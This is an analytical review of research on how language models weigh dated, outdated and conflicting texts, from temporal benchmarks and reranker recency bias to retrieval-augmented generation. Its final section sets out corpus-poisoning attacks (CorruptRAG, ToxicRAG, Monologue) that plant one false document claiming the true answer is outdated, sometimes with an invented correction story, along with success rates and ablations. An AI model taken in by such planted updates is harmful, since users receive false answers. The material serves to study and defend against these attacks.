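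In one question, the model must name the university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. The first text describes his time at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The second, a news report dated 15 December 2038, describes him as having just completed 14 years at Macquarie University in Sydney. That means he started in 2024 and was still there in 2030, so Yang and colleagues count Macquarie as correct. ("Attended" is a poor fit, because the report describes a researcher's career, not a student's.) ConflictBank treats the same report as false and counts Macquarie as an error. Yang and colleagues' scoring is reasonable only because the question specifies 2030.

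GPT-5 answered 68.0% of the temporal questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 61.9%. Two open models from OpenAI, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, scored 64.5% and 63.2%. Llama-3.1-70B scored 49.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 19.5%. Six of the seven models did better on these questions than on the other two kinds of conflict that had a single right answer. The five highest scorers got between 32% and 38% of the questions wrong, although they could reason step by step and most items had only two or three texts. The scores do not show whether the wrong answers came from memory, from the text for the wrong year or from faulty arithmetic.

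Inside Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could tell temporal conflicts from consistent texts earlier than most other kinds of conflict. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the explicit time markers, but the classifier could simply have learned to recognise longer inputs without using the dates. The researchers made each consistent version by keeping only the texts that fitted one timestamp, so it usually had fewer texts than the version with a conflict.

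Their other main finding was that when models summarised texts that disagreed, the first text contributed most to the summary. They measured this with Shapley values, which give the average change in the probability of a response when one text is added to different combinations of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries about people who share a name, the first text accounted for 69.0% of the total, compared with about 34% under an even split. It still accounted for 59.0% after they shuffled the texts, so the content of the first text cannot explain the preference.

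Su and colleagues found the reverse in larger models, which favoured the last passage. The tasks differ, since one measures influence on a summary and the other the choice between fixed answers. Experiments with dates should therefore present every pair of texts in both orders, because neither position is a safe default.

The team also tried to correct the preference inside the models. For each layer, they computed the average internal vector *μ* for single texts and the average *c* for all the texts together, and then pushed the model's vector *h* in the direction from *c* to *μ*:

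h ← h + αu, where u = (μ − c) / ‖μ − c‖.

With α set to 1, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on temporal questions from 19.5% to 38.7%. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model hardly improved, from 63.2% to 64.1%. The smaller model had evidently failed some questions it could answer when it used the texts more evenly, so a wrong answer to a dated question does not always mean that a model cannot handle dates.

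### A version that changes only the year

ConflictBank has the questions, remembered answers and false answers that a cleaner test would need, but it lacks past-dated and undated versions of the same false passage. An experimenter could create these versions by replacing or removing every date in a temporal passage and leaving all other words unchanged. The texts should be single sentences, to leave room for the date to have an effect, and should concern relations with only one value at a time, such as who runs a company.

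The year in the question should vary as well. Suppose that a false text names an invented person as the head of Apple in 2031, and that the model has memorised Tim Cook as the head in 2019. Asked about 2019, a model that handles dates correctly should answer "Cook", because the text makes no claim about that year. If adding "2031" to the text makes the invented name more common in answers about 2019, the late date has wrongly given the text more weight. In answers about 2031, the invented name may only show that the model has matched the year in the question to the year in the text. Answers to questions without a year are the hardest to interpret, yet ConflictBank's main results are based on such questions.

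If the past-dated version ("2019") and the future-dated version ("2031") were both more persuasive than the undated text, the model would be responding to the presence of a precise detail. If only the "2031" version were more persuasive, the model would be responding to how late the date is, or at least to its falling outside the period its training data covers. A date between the training cutoff and today would help to distinguish these two explanations, provided that the prompt states today's date.

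*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) shows that changing only a passage's date is practical. Adding an artificial publication date to passages, without altering their content, changed how models ranked them. However, the passages were competing with each other, not with the model's memory.

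## Added dates and outdated passages: how models choose among retrieved texts

If an operator uses a language model as a reranker, dates can affect an answer before any text reaches the generator. Fang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* by adding invented publication dates to passages. All seven of their models appeared to rank passages higher when the dates were newer. The preference is probably real, but the main measure would have risen after almost any change to the ranking. In experiments that mix current and outdated passages, models often answer from the outdated one even when both dates are included.

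### Pages that only look fresh

Search engines often rank recently updated pages higher, on the assumption that readers want newer content, and website owners have long exploited this. Fang and colleagues cite web studies from 2004 and 2009 as evidence that most updates are minor. Fixing a typo or changing the formatting can reset a page's "Last updated on" line without changing its substance.

Suppose on 5 October 2026 a website owner corrects a typo in the 2023 profile of Tim Cook. The profile now has a later date than the September report that John Ternus has taken over. The new date is accurate for the edit, but nobody has checked whether Cook is still chief executive. A reader who takes the edit date as the date of the claim would prefer the outdated page.

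### Ranking a hundred passages twice

The researchers used 129 queries from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning Tracks of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. For each query, they took the 100 passages ranked highest by BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query. A language model then sorted these passages by relevance, working through the list in groups of ten.

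Next, they put a date line in front of every passage in the sorted list. The last passage got "Published on: 2025/01/01." and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the top passage appeared to come from 1926. The model then sorted the list again with the same prompt, which asked only about relevance. A model that sorted only by date, newest first, would have reversed the list.

To measure the change, let rᵢ be the rank of passage *i* before the dates were added and rᵢ′ its rank afterwards. For *N* passages,

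average rank shift = (1/N) Σᵢ |rᵢ′ − rᵢ|.

The other main measure compares the years at the top of the list. If yⱼ is the year of the passage in place *j* before the second sorting and yⱼ′ the year of the passage there afterwards, then

year shift in the top K = (1/K) Σⱼ (yⱼ′ − yⱼ), summed over the first K places.

The table gives both measures for the two sets of queries. The last column comes from a separate test that used pairs of passages and only four of the models.

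| Model | Average rank shift, 2021 | Average rank shift, 2022 | Top-10 year shift, 2021 | Top-10 year shift, 2022 | Pair preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12.1% |
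| Llama-3-70B | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 21.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 25.2% |

The top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average. GPT-3.5 made the largest single move, 95 places, and every model moved at least one passage by 61 places or more. Larger models generally changed their rankings less than smaller ones from the same developer.

These shifts are small compared with what was possible, so relevance still determined most of the order. A complete reversal would have made the top ten 90 years newer. A random shuffle would have made it 45 years newer on average and moved the average passage about 33 places, whereas Llama-3-8B moved it 5.3 places.

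### Why almost any reordering makes the top newer

Before the second sorting, each passage's year was 1925 plus its rank. The year shift in the top K is therefore the average old rank of the passages now in the top K, minus (K + 1)/2. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so its year shift could not be negative, and it would be zero only if the same ten passages stayed in the top ten.

One misplaced passage can produce a large year shift. If the passage in place 58 moves into the top ten and pushes out the one in place 10, the shift is (58 − 10)/10, or 4.8 years, which is the largest average in the table. The shift would be the same whether the later date caused the move or the model made a random error.

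Fang and colleagues point out that the top ten started with the lowest possible average year, and treat any positive shift as a sign that the model favours newer passages. They also report that the shifts differ significantly from zero. But this is weak evidence of such a preference, because the measure cannot fall below zero and any instability in the ranking raises it. The average rank shift has the same problem, since it is positive whenever any passage changes position.

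Fang and colleagues also found that the upper part of the list became newer and the lower part older, with little change near the middle. Random mixing would produce this pattern too, because it brings the average date of each part of the list closer to the average of the whole. However, the changes were larger at the top than at the bottom, which would not be expected from random mixing alone. The dates might explain this difference, but so might the sorting procedure, which treats the two ends differently. It works through overlapping groups so that a passage from far down the list can keep moving up, and they did not measure its effect on a list without dates.

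The experiment would need at least two controls. One is a second sorting of the same list without dates, to show how much the ranking changes on its own. The other is a sorting with a neutral line, about as long as the date, in front of every passage. Fang and colleagues report neither. One sentence in their description could mean that both sortings started from the BM25 order. If so, repeating the sorting without dates should give nearly the same list, because they used settings that minimise randomness, and the neutral line would be the important control.

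Positional bias may have worked in the opposite direction. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) argues that models fine-tuned for ranking put too much weight on passages near the start of their input. If the general-purpose models here share this bias, it would have helped the oldest-dated passages keep their places. The measured shift would then understate the effect of the later dates.

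An experimenter could separate the effect of the dates from that of the disturbance by also running the test with the newest date at the top. If the top ten became 4.8 years newer when the oldest dates started at the top, and 4.8 years older when the newest dates did, the dates would have no net effect. If the top ten became only 1 year older in the second arrangement, the average of +4.8 and −1, about 1.9 years, would be a rough estimate of the preference for newer dates.

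### Pairs of equally relevant passages

The pairwise test gives somewhat better evidence because it does not depend on a long list that starts in date order. Human judges had graded passages for the 2021 queries from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and Fang and colleagues paired passages with the same grade. A model first chose the more relevant passage in each pair, with no dates attached. The researchers then dated its choice 1 January 1980 and the other passage 1 January 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order.

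Averaged over queries, the four models reversed between 8.9% and 25.2% of their choices. The rate varied widely, and on one query Llama-3-70B reversed 81% of its choices between passages graded 2. All four models reversed their choices least often when both passages were irrelevant. The most affected model still kept about three quarters of its choices when the dates differed by 45 years.

Some of the reversals would probably have happened without a date difference. A model may have only a slight preference between two equally relevant passages, and any change to the prompt might reverse its choice. Giving both passages the same date would show how often this happens. If Llama-3-8B reversed 10% of its choices under that condition, the difference in dates would account for only about 15 of its 25 percentage points.

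The fixed order can also hide an effect of dates, because a model that always picks the first passage never reverses its choice. It seems unaffected by dates, but it is choosing by position regardless of what the passages contain. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which tested preferences for different kinds of sources, dealt with this by presenting every conflict in both orders.

Neither test separates a preference for new dates from a penalty on very old ones. The year 1980 predates the web, and many web passages would contradict that date by mentioning something later. A model could rank a passage lower because its date is implausible, yet treat 2015 and 2025 alike. An experimenter could check this by comparing each dated passage with an undated one and by using smaller gaps between dates. Fang and colleagues leave the size of the gap to future work.

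The four models in the pair test came out in 2024, so 1 January 2025 was later than anything in their training data, and the prompt didn't give the present date. If the dates did cause the reversals, then a date later than a model's training data does not by itself make the model reject a passage as irrelevant. Models responded quite differently when Peng and colleagues asked them whether future-dated passages were misinformation.

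Judging relevance is different from deciding what to believe, and the models never answered the queries, so the results contain no memorization ratio. The study also did not separate queries where a newer page is more relevant, such as who runs Apple, from those where the date should make no difference, such as the structure of a cell. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and there seems to be no published replication on current ones.

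### Outdated passages beside current ones

A strong preference for later dates would help a model when its search results include both an old fact and the new one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with real changes in Wikipedia. They compared monthly copies from June to November 2024, extracted sentences whose facts had changed, and had Llama-3.1-70B write a question for each, with a current and an outdated answer. For example, the Master of the Horse (an office in the British royal household) changed from Lord de Mauley in the June copy to Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy.

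The main tests used 10,000 of the collection's 96,124 questions. The prompt gave today's date as 1 November 2024 and included a "Last Modified Time" for each document. It instructed the model to give an answer that was up to date as of 1 November 2024, or to reply "Unsure".

The table shows the share of correct answers in two comparisons. The first two columns each use three passages in order of relevance, including the current one. In one column, the other two passages are merely distracting, and in the other column, one of those two is outdated. The last two columns use only the current and the outdated passage, and vary which comes first. The figures for GPT-4o come from a smaller set of 1,000 questions.

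| Model | Three passages, none outdated | Three passages, one outdated | Two passages, current first | Two passages, outdated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% | 78.4% | 74.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 42.1% | 70.0% |

Replacing one irrelevant, distracting passage with an outdated one lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 23 percentage points. Wrong answers rose from about 4% or 5% to between 14% and 20%, and the rest of the drop came from more "Unsure" answers. Adding distracting passages did far less damage; going from two to six lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by less than half a point.

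Passage order affected the accuracy of both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, though it should not matter to a model that compares dates. Qwen2.5-7B was right 28 percentage points more often when the outdated passage came first, which fits a tendency to rely on the last passage. Llama-3.1-70B was right 15 points more often when the current passage came first, which fits a tendency to rely on the first. Sorting documents from newest to oldest would therefore help Llama-3.1-70B and harm Qwen2.5-7B.

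Ouyang and colleagues did not run a version without dates or without the instruction to be current, so *HoH* cannot show whether the dates helped. The dates were also much closer together than in the ranking experiment. In the printed examples, successive versions are only a month apart, and the two passages may be almost identical except for the changed fact. A preference that affects rankings when dates are 45 years apart may have little effect when they are one month apart.

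The models did much worse when they received only an outdated passage and a distracting one. Llama-3.1-70B answered 83.1% of the questions wrongly in this condition. Without any documents, it mostly replied "Unsure" and gave wrong answers to 28.6%. Ouyang and colleagues see this as dangerous overconfidence, but a careful reader would often have given the same answers. If a fact has a 25% chance of changing each year, the chance that it has changed in the five months since June is only about 11%. The questions cover only facts that did change, which makes trusting a fairly recent passage look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

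Without documents, the models correctly answered at most 9.4% of the questions about the new facts. However, some of the outdated answers may have come from memory rather than the passage, since a model whose training ended in 2023 could have learned that Lord de Mauley held the office.

The researchers also showed models an answer with both passages and asked whether the answer was the most current. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the outdated answer as outdated in 58.5% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 41.3%. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.2% of questions correctly when it had judged both the current and the outdated answer correctly, and 24.7% when it had misjudged both.

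Ouyang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B gave a wrong answer to 35.9% of the questions on which it recognised the outdated answer as outdated but also rejected the current one. They conclude that a model can identify old information and use it anyway, but rejecting both answers doesn't show that the model could tell them apart.

### Stating when a document stopped applying

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) come closer to testing whether dates help in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. In most of their tests, an outdated document contradicts a fact the model already remembers, and the remembered fact has the later date.

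If models gave more weight to newer sources, they should resist outdated documents. Even without an instruction to trust it, an outdated document overturned 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of one Qwen model's. An instruction to follow the "dated documentation" where it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In a test of the newer GPT-5.5, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Because the documents were old, a late date cannot explain these errors.

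Models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. Where a model had already answered correctly, the up-to-date document also agreed with its memory, so the result does not separate a preference for newer text from a preference for text that matches memory.

Ahmed and colleagues also varied the outdated document's heading. When the prompt already told the model to follow the document, calling it "most current" had no detectable further effect. This suggests that a bare claim to be recent is not very persuasive, but the test had only 51 questions for Qwen and 53 for Llama and could have missed a modest effect.

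For a cleaner comparison, the researchers selected 50 changes with a known date at which the old guidance stopped applying. They kept the old document, the question and the answer options the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. One date fell while the guidance was valid and the other after something had replaced it. They then computed

applicability gap = old-answer rate while valid − old-answer rate after replacement.

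If a model gives the old answer in 90% of cases before the change and 80% afterwards, the gap is 10 points. A model that used the dates perfectly would have a gap of 100 points.

Four models with 7 to 72 billion weights had only small gaps when they had to rely on the dates alone. The researchers then added a statement of when the old guidance stopped applying. With this statement in prose, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47. With the same information in a small table, both switched correctly in all 50. The smaller models improved less.

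The weak response to dates alone is partly due to missing information. A document dated 2010 doesn't show whether its advice lapsed in 2012 or 2022. A reader who doesn't remember the change can only estimate how likely one is, as in the calculation with *h*. The added statement removes that uncertainty, so the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models could clearly do.

Experiments on the models' internal vectors support this. For each large model, the researchers took up to 20 cases in which it already preferred the right answer for each date. They copied the vectors at the question's date from the prompt where the guidance was valid into the prompt where it had lapsed. In Llama-3.1-70B, this moved the preference towards the old answer by 7.82 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), which multiplies the odds by about 2,500. In Qwen2.5-72B, the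 shift was 23.08 logits. Copying the vectors at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the preference by no more than 0.04 logits.

Some of the attention heads involved also handled ordinary date comparisons and decisions about other thresholds, so the models seem to use a general mechanism for comparing quantities, which works once the prompt supplies the right two dates. These results come from questions with fixed answer options and may not carry over to free-form text.

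### Rules with several versions

Official texts often state when one rule replaces another. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, built a test called TIDE from 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. An amendment in this collection names the rule it changes and gives the date the change takes effect. The older version remains correct for the period it covered, so a model that always chose the newest document would get questions about that period wrong.

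One question is about a flight crew member's duty-free baggage allowance, which was 100 US dollars in 2012, 300 from 2016 and 150 in 2025. Others are about the rule that applied "six years later" than some event, so the model must first work out the year. A model wrote the 3,050 questions from the documents, and two customs experts corrected or replaced the ones they found faulty.

Nine models answered each question from memory, then with about ten retrieved clauses, and then with the full source documents for that question. The table gives strict accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five of the eight task types.

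| Task | GPT-5.2, memory | GPT-5.2, retrieved | GPT-5.2, full documents | Claude, memory | Claude, retrieved | Claude, full documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one document | 41.8% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 30.1% | 94.1% | 88.0% |
| Combine several dated versions | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 30.7% | 62.0% | 64.1% |
| Work out the date first | 11.1% | 32.4% | 59.7% | 3.8% | 48.0% | 68.0% |
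| Put changes in order | 25.7% | 31.4% | 66.2% | 17.4% | 26.0% | 60.0% |
| Correct a false premise | 1.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% | 1.8% | 22.1% | 14.7% |

The abstract of *Time Present and Time Past* highlights two scores that GPT-5.2 got with the full documents, 59.7% for working out the date and 26.7% for correcting a false premise. Claude had the best score for working out the date, at 68.0%, and Kimi-K2.5 had the best for correcting a false premise, at 27.6%. No model averaged more than 68.5% over all eight tasks.

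Claude found a value in a single retrieved document 94.1% of the time but was right in only 62.0% of the cases that involved several versions. Part of this gap comes from retrieval, because the search matched text by meaning without favouring any period and could miss an amendment that the answer depended on. GPT-5.2's accuracy at ordering changes more than doubled when it received the full documents instead of selected clauses.

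Even with the full documents, the models fell well short of the near-perfect results that Ahmed and colleagues obtained by stating when guidance had lapsed. The customs documents contain the same kind of information, but the models had to find it in texts of up to 169 pages and connect it to the right rule. The documents also mix Bangla and English, and 97% of them give dates in two calendars. Sobhani and colleagues did not test the documents without dates, so their experiment, like *HoH*, cannot show how much the dates helped.

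The scoring was also strict. If an answer needed one date, the model received no credit for getting it wrong. If an answer needed several, the model had to give them all to get credit for the meaning. Questions about several versions required longer answers than those about a single document, so some of the difference in scores may come from missing details rather than from choosing the wrong version.

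The scoring matters most for the false-premise task, in which the model reads a fluent but false statement about a customs rule and then a question about it. Sobhani and colleagues conclude from the low scores that models favour such statements over the official text, and they compare this to a user pasting a superseded rule into a prompt. However, the false statements in the printed examples were never true, so they do not test how a model handles an outdated passage. One, for example, says that an order from June 2016 amended one rule when it amended another. A model could also recognise the error and still score poorly because it left out a date that the full correction required.

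Another task suggests that this happened often. When the researchers altered one detail of a statement and asked whether it was accurate, the nine models flagged an average of 91.4% of the altered statements after reading the full documents, but correctly explained the error in only 49.3%. The score for the false-premise task depends on giving the right correction.

The models also rejected many true statements. With the full documents, GPT-5.2 flagged 95.3% of the altered statements but judged only 80.3% of all statements correctly. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 257 altered and 241 unaltered statements, which would mean GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 36% of the unaltered ones.

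## Poisoned documents that present a false answer as an update

In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, two large models switched to the right answer almost every time once the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying. An attacker can make a similar claim about an answer that is still correct. Three published attacks on RAG systems do this with one false document per question, and in most tests they succeeded on more than half of the questions. The experiments provide some evidence that describing an update makes a false answer more persuasive, but almost none that a date does, because none of them changed only a document's date.

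*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, classes such attacks as corpus poisoning. The attacker adds misleading documents to the collection that the system searches but does not change the model. In prompt injection, the added document instead contains instructions for the model, such as to ignore the other results. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

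### Contradicting the true answer or explaining it away

A search for Apple's chief executive in October 2026 might return five pages, four naming John Ternus and one, planted by an attacker, naming an invented person. If the planted page only states the invented name, it conflicts with the other four, and a reader who counts sources will reject it. If it adds that the invented person replaced Ternus last week, all five pages can be accurate, because the other four describe an earlier time. The model's memory of Tim Cook as chief executive can also be accurate for an earlier time. The false update therefore doesn't have to outweigh the evidence for the true answer, because it explains why that evidence exists.

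This works most naturally for facts that can change. For a permanent fact, such as who acted in a film, the attacker has to claim that the record has changed, for example because archivists found an old mistake. Although this is a claimed correction rather than a change in the fact itself, it also explains why so many sources and the model's own memory agree on the old answer. A careful reader should find it less convincing because, by the odds calculation given earlier, a late date adds nothing to the case for a new value when the fact cannot change. The case then depends entirely on how reliable the page is.

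### Four attacks and what their documents claim

PoisonedRAG, the attack that later work usually takes as its baseline, supports a false answer with text written by a language model. In its standard form, it relies on planting five false texts for each question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a normal system on 50 questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five results. Five false texts would therefore outnumber the true ones, but they also take more work to plant and are easier to notice.

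Zhang and colleagues propose CorruptRAG, an attack that uses one text. The text presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as supported by the latest data. The first version, CorruptRAG-AS, has fixed wording. In the second, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the text to make it read more naturally. The researchers base the design on "LLMs' tendency to trust recent information", which they take as given.

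ToxicRAG, by Lu and colleagues, adds an invented reason for the change. Its documents begin with the accepted answer, describe a fictitious event that overturned it, and list institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. In one example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. The right answer is Greg Wise, but the false document says that newly examined studio contracts name Hugh Grant, and it credits the finding to the British Film Institute and other bodies.

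*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack, called Monologue, developed independently of *Set the Clock*. It goes further in conceding the true answer, presenting it as the established historical record before reporting a later correction. The attacker also queries the target system beforehand to find out which sources it treats as reliable. In the example the paper prints in full, the poisoned text states that the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* was first listed with 23 episodes, which is the correct number, and that later studio records "confirm" 24. Llama-3.1-8B repeated this account and answered 24.

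A useful comparison is AuthChain, which Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed in *One Shot Dominance* for questions that link several facts. It also uses one document, and makes its false answer credible with a chain of supporting evidence and signs of institutional authority. According to Zhao and colleagues, it does not acknowledge the previous answer. If a claimed update is what persuades models, the three update attacks should do better than AuthChain.

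### Success rates with one document per question

Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks under matched conditions, with one false document for each of 100 questions from three collections. The search covered the full collections, which held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages each, and passed the top five passages to Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer.

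| Attack | Main support for the false answer | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Fluent text that states it | 34% | 33% | 14% |
| Prompt injection | An instruction to give it | 49% | 56% | 48% |
| AuthChain | Evidence and authority | 58% | 63% | 33% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | The true answer is outdated | 65% | 49% | 60% |
| Monologue | The true answer was right until a correction | 82% | 82% | 40% |

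Monologue beat AuthChain by 24 points on Natural Questions and 19 on HotpotQA, both well beyond what chance would explain. On MS MARCO the difference was only 7 points, which could be chance, and CorruptRAG-AK beat both. Zhao and colleagues suspect that CorruptRAG-AK's more direct wording suits the keyword-heavy queries in MS MARCO. But CorruptRAG-AK did worse than AuthChain on HotpotQA, so claiming that the old answer is outdated does not reliably work better than appealing to authority.

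The advantage also depends on the model. When Gemma 4 (12 billion weights) and Phi-4 (14 billion) replaced Llama, AuthChain beat Monologue in five of six comparisons, by 1 to 10 points. Across the four models and three collections, Monologue averaged 60.4%, CorruptRAG-AK 55.6% and AuthChain 52.6%, and each scored highest in four of the twelve cases.

Success rates like these overstate how often a document overturns a correct answer. Before the attack, the system had answered 66 of the Natural Questions items correctly. Monologue succeeded on 52 of those (78.8%). Its other 30 successes were among the 34 questions the system had already failed. On MS MARCO, the system had answered 87 questions correctly, and Monologue succeeded on 37.9% of those. Models seem to accept a false update more easily when they had no firm answer before, as Wu and colleagues found for false pages in general.

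The papers on CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG report higher figures for their own attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested four GPT models, up to GPT-4o, on questions from the same three collections. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of the questions, compared with 52% to 83% for PoisonedRAG when it was limited to one text and had no access to the search model. But they prompted the models to answer from the retrieved texts and had the judge check only whether a response contained the false answer, so a response that mentioned both the correct and the false answer without choosing could have counted as a success.

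Lu and colleagues report success rates for ToxicRAG of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO, across four models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Their collections were tiny. For Natural Questions, the system searched 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 false ones, and false documents took up 47% of the top five places. ToxicRAG's lead over the best competing attack was 0 to 11 points, but these figures come from single runs, and different attacks may have faced different questions. A later run of ToxicRAG with apparently the same settings scored 71% on Natural Questions instead of 88%. This 17-point difference is larger than any of its leads, so these results cannot establish that ToxicRAG is better than the alternatives.

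Its MS MARCO results are more informative, because there the search covered 9,139 genuine passages and often missed the false ones. At least one ToxicRAG document reached the top five for 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. PoisonedRAG documents reached the top five for 88% of the questions, but the attack succeeded on only 34% to 43%. When a ToxicRAG document was retrieved, the model apparently nearly always gave the false answer. This is an estimate, because the retrieval figures count false documents written for any question, but it suggests that a document's content mattered more than its rank in the search results.

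In all of these tests, the researchers put the false documents straight into a research database. An attacker on the open web would first have to get a page into the collection. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many systems draw on sites that anyone can edit, and they cite Carlini and colleagues (2024), who showed how an attacker could manipulate Wikipedia pages. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular system would allow it. *One Shot Dominance* lists private databases and databases with strict content checks as untested. The success rates therefore don't account for how often a false page would get into a collection.

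A false page in the collection may be hard to notice from the system's overall performance. When Zhao and colleagues added 100 Monologue documents at once, none appeared in the top five results for 100 unrelated questions, and correct answers to those questions fell only from 62 to 61.

### What the claim of an update contributes

AuthChain and Monologue differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which part of a document persuades the model. Zhao and colleagues also varied the parts of their own documents on Natural Questions. Each document could acknowledge the true answer as formerly accepted, deny it outright or leave it out. It could also include or omit the story of how the record was corrected.

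| Treatment of the true answer | With the correction story | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 82% | 65% |
| Denied | 73% | 64% |
| Not mentioned | 60% | 55% |

The story about corrected records worked best when the document also acknowledged the true answer. Adding the story raised success by 17 points in that case, compared with 9 when the document denied the true answer and 5 when it left it out. The full version, which had both the story and the acknowledgement, succeeded on 24 questions where the version with the story but no mention of the true answer failed. The reverse happened on only 2 questions, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. This fits the idea that an update is persuasive because it accounts for the older evidence. If the document never mentions what the records used to show, there is less for the story to explain.

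The results give weaker support to the idea that models resist documents that flatly deny the true answer. With the story, acknowledging the true answer did 9 points better than denying it, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). Without the story, the two were practically equal, at 65% and 64%. Denying the true answer also did better than leaving it out, by 13 points with the story and 9 without it, which is the opposite of what should happen if open contradiction made models less likely to accept the false answer.

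When Kortukov and colleagues added the remembered answer after a document, with nothing to show that it was wrong, the model became more likely to give that answer. Here the document includes the old name with a reason to discard it, and the effect is the opposite. The wording around the old answer therefore seems to matter more than whether it appears. This also makes it less likely that naming the person who has left greatly weakens the effect of an honest report of a change.

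Zhao and colleagues start from the premise that models favour memory or other retrieved evidence over a contradictory text, citing earlier work on knowledge conflicts, including that of Xie and colleagues. With coherent passages, Xie and colleagues found that models relied heavily on memory only when other text supported the remembered answer. Poisoning attacks usually meet this condition, because a single poisoned document is normally retrieved alongside genuine ones. The attacks therefore test the poisoned document against both memory and other text, so their success rates cannot be converted into memorization ratios.

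Zhang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a text presented as an update can lead a model to discount texts that contradict it. In one test, the defender added five true texts for every question and passed ten results to the model instead of five. PoisonedRAG's success rate then fell from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions and from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA, as one would expect if the number of texts supporting each answer affects the model's output. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AS, which uses one text that calls the others outdated, fell only from 97% to 80% and from 98% to 74%. The two attacks differ in other ways too, but a majority of true texts evidently has much less effect when another text calls them outdated.

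Part of Monologue's success comes from revising drafts rather than from presenting the false answer as an update. The attacker tests each draft on a separate model and revises those that fail to persuade it. Without this step, success on Natural Questions fell from 82% to 72%. Questioning the target system had no clear benefit. Documents written without it succeeded on 73% of the questions in Natural Questions, 77% in HotpotQA and 41% in MS MARCO, and none of these results differed significantly from the full attack's.

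### What the date contributes

Words such as "outdated" and "latest" can present a text as newer without giving it a date. Zhang and colleagues tested how much such words matter by deleting one at a time from the CorruptRAG texts. Deleting "latest" had the largest effect, lowering the success rate of CorruptRAG-AS on Natural Questions from 97% to 91%. Deleting "outdated" lowered it by 5 percentage points, "incorrect" by 4 and "correct" by 3. On the other two collections, and for CorruptRAG-AK on all three, no deletion lowered the success rate by more than 3 points.

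No single word about time was therefore essential, and words about time mattered little more than words about correctness. But a text without "latest" still contained "outdated", so the model could have read it as an update. The results also started so close to 100% that it was hard to measure how much each word mattered. A better test would remove every reference to time at once and use a weaker document.

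Many of the target questions could not have had a new answer. CorruptRAG's examples include which part of a cell is the centre of heredity, which country won the first football World Cup, and which county a town in California is in. ToxicRAG's include a film's cast, a university's founding year and an actor's directorial debut. If Llama or GPT-4o-mini changes such an answer because a document calls it "outdated", the model does not account for whether the fact could have changed at all. This is not evidence that the models overestimate how fast facts change, because the winner of the 1930 World Cup cannot change. The papers do not report success separately for facts that can change and facts that cannot, so they do not show whether presenting a false answer as an update works better when an update is plausible.

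The printed documents rarely give actual dates. The CorruptRAG texts have none, and ToxicRAG's examples typically call a discovery "recent" without saying when it took place. Monologue's design allows for a dated correction, but the only date in its *Chicago Fire* document, 29 January 2013, belongs to the old count of 23 episodes. The new count comes from "subsequent" records. The date is also impossible, because the series was still in its first season then and nobody could have confirmed the length of the fourth. Llama-3.1-8B still accepted the document, which is one example of a model not checking a date against other information it might have had.

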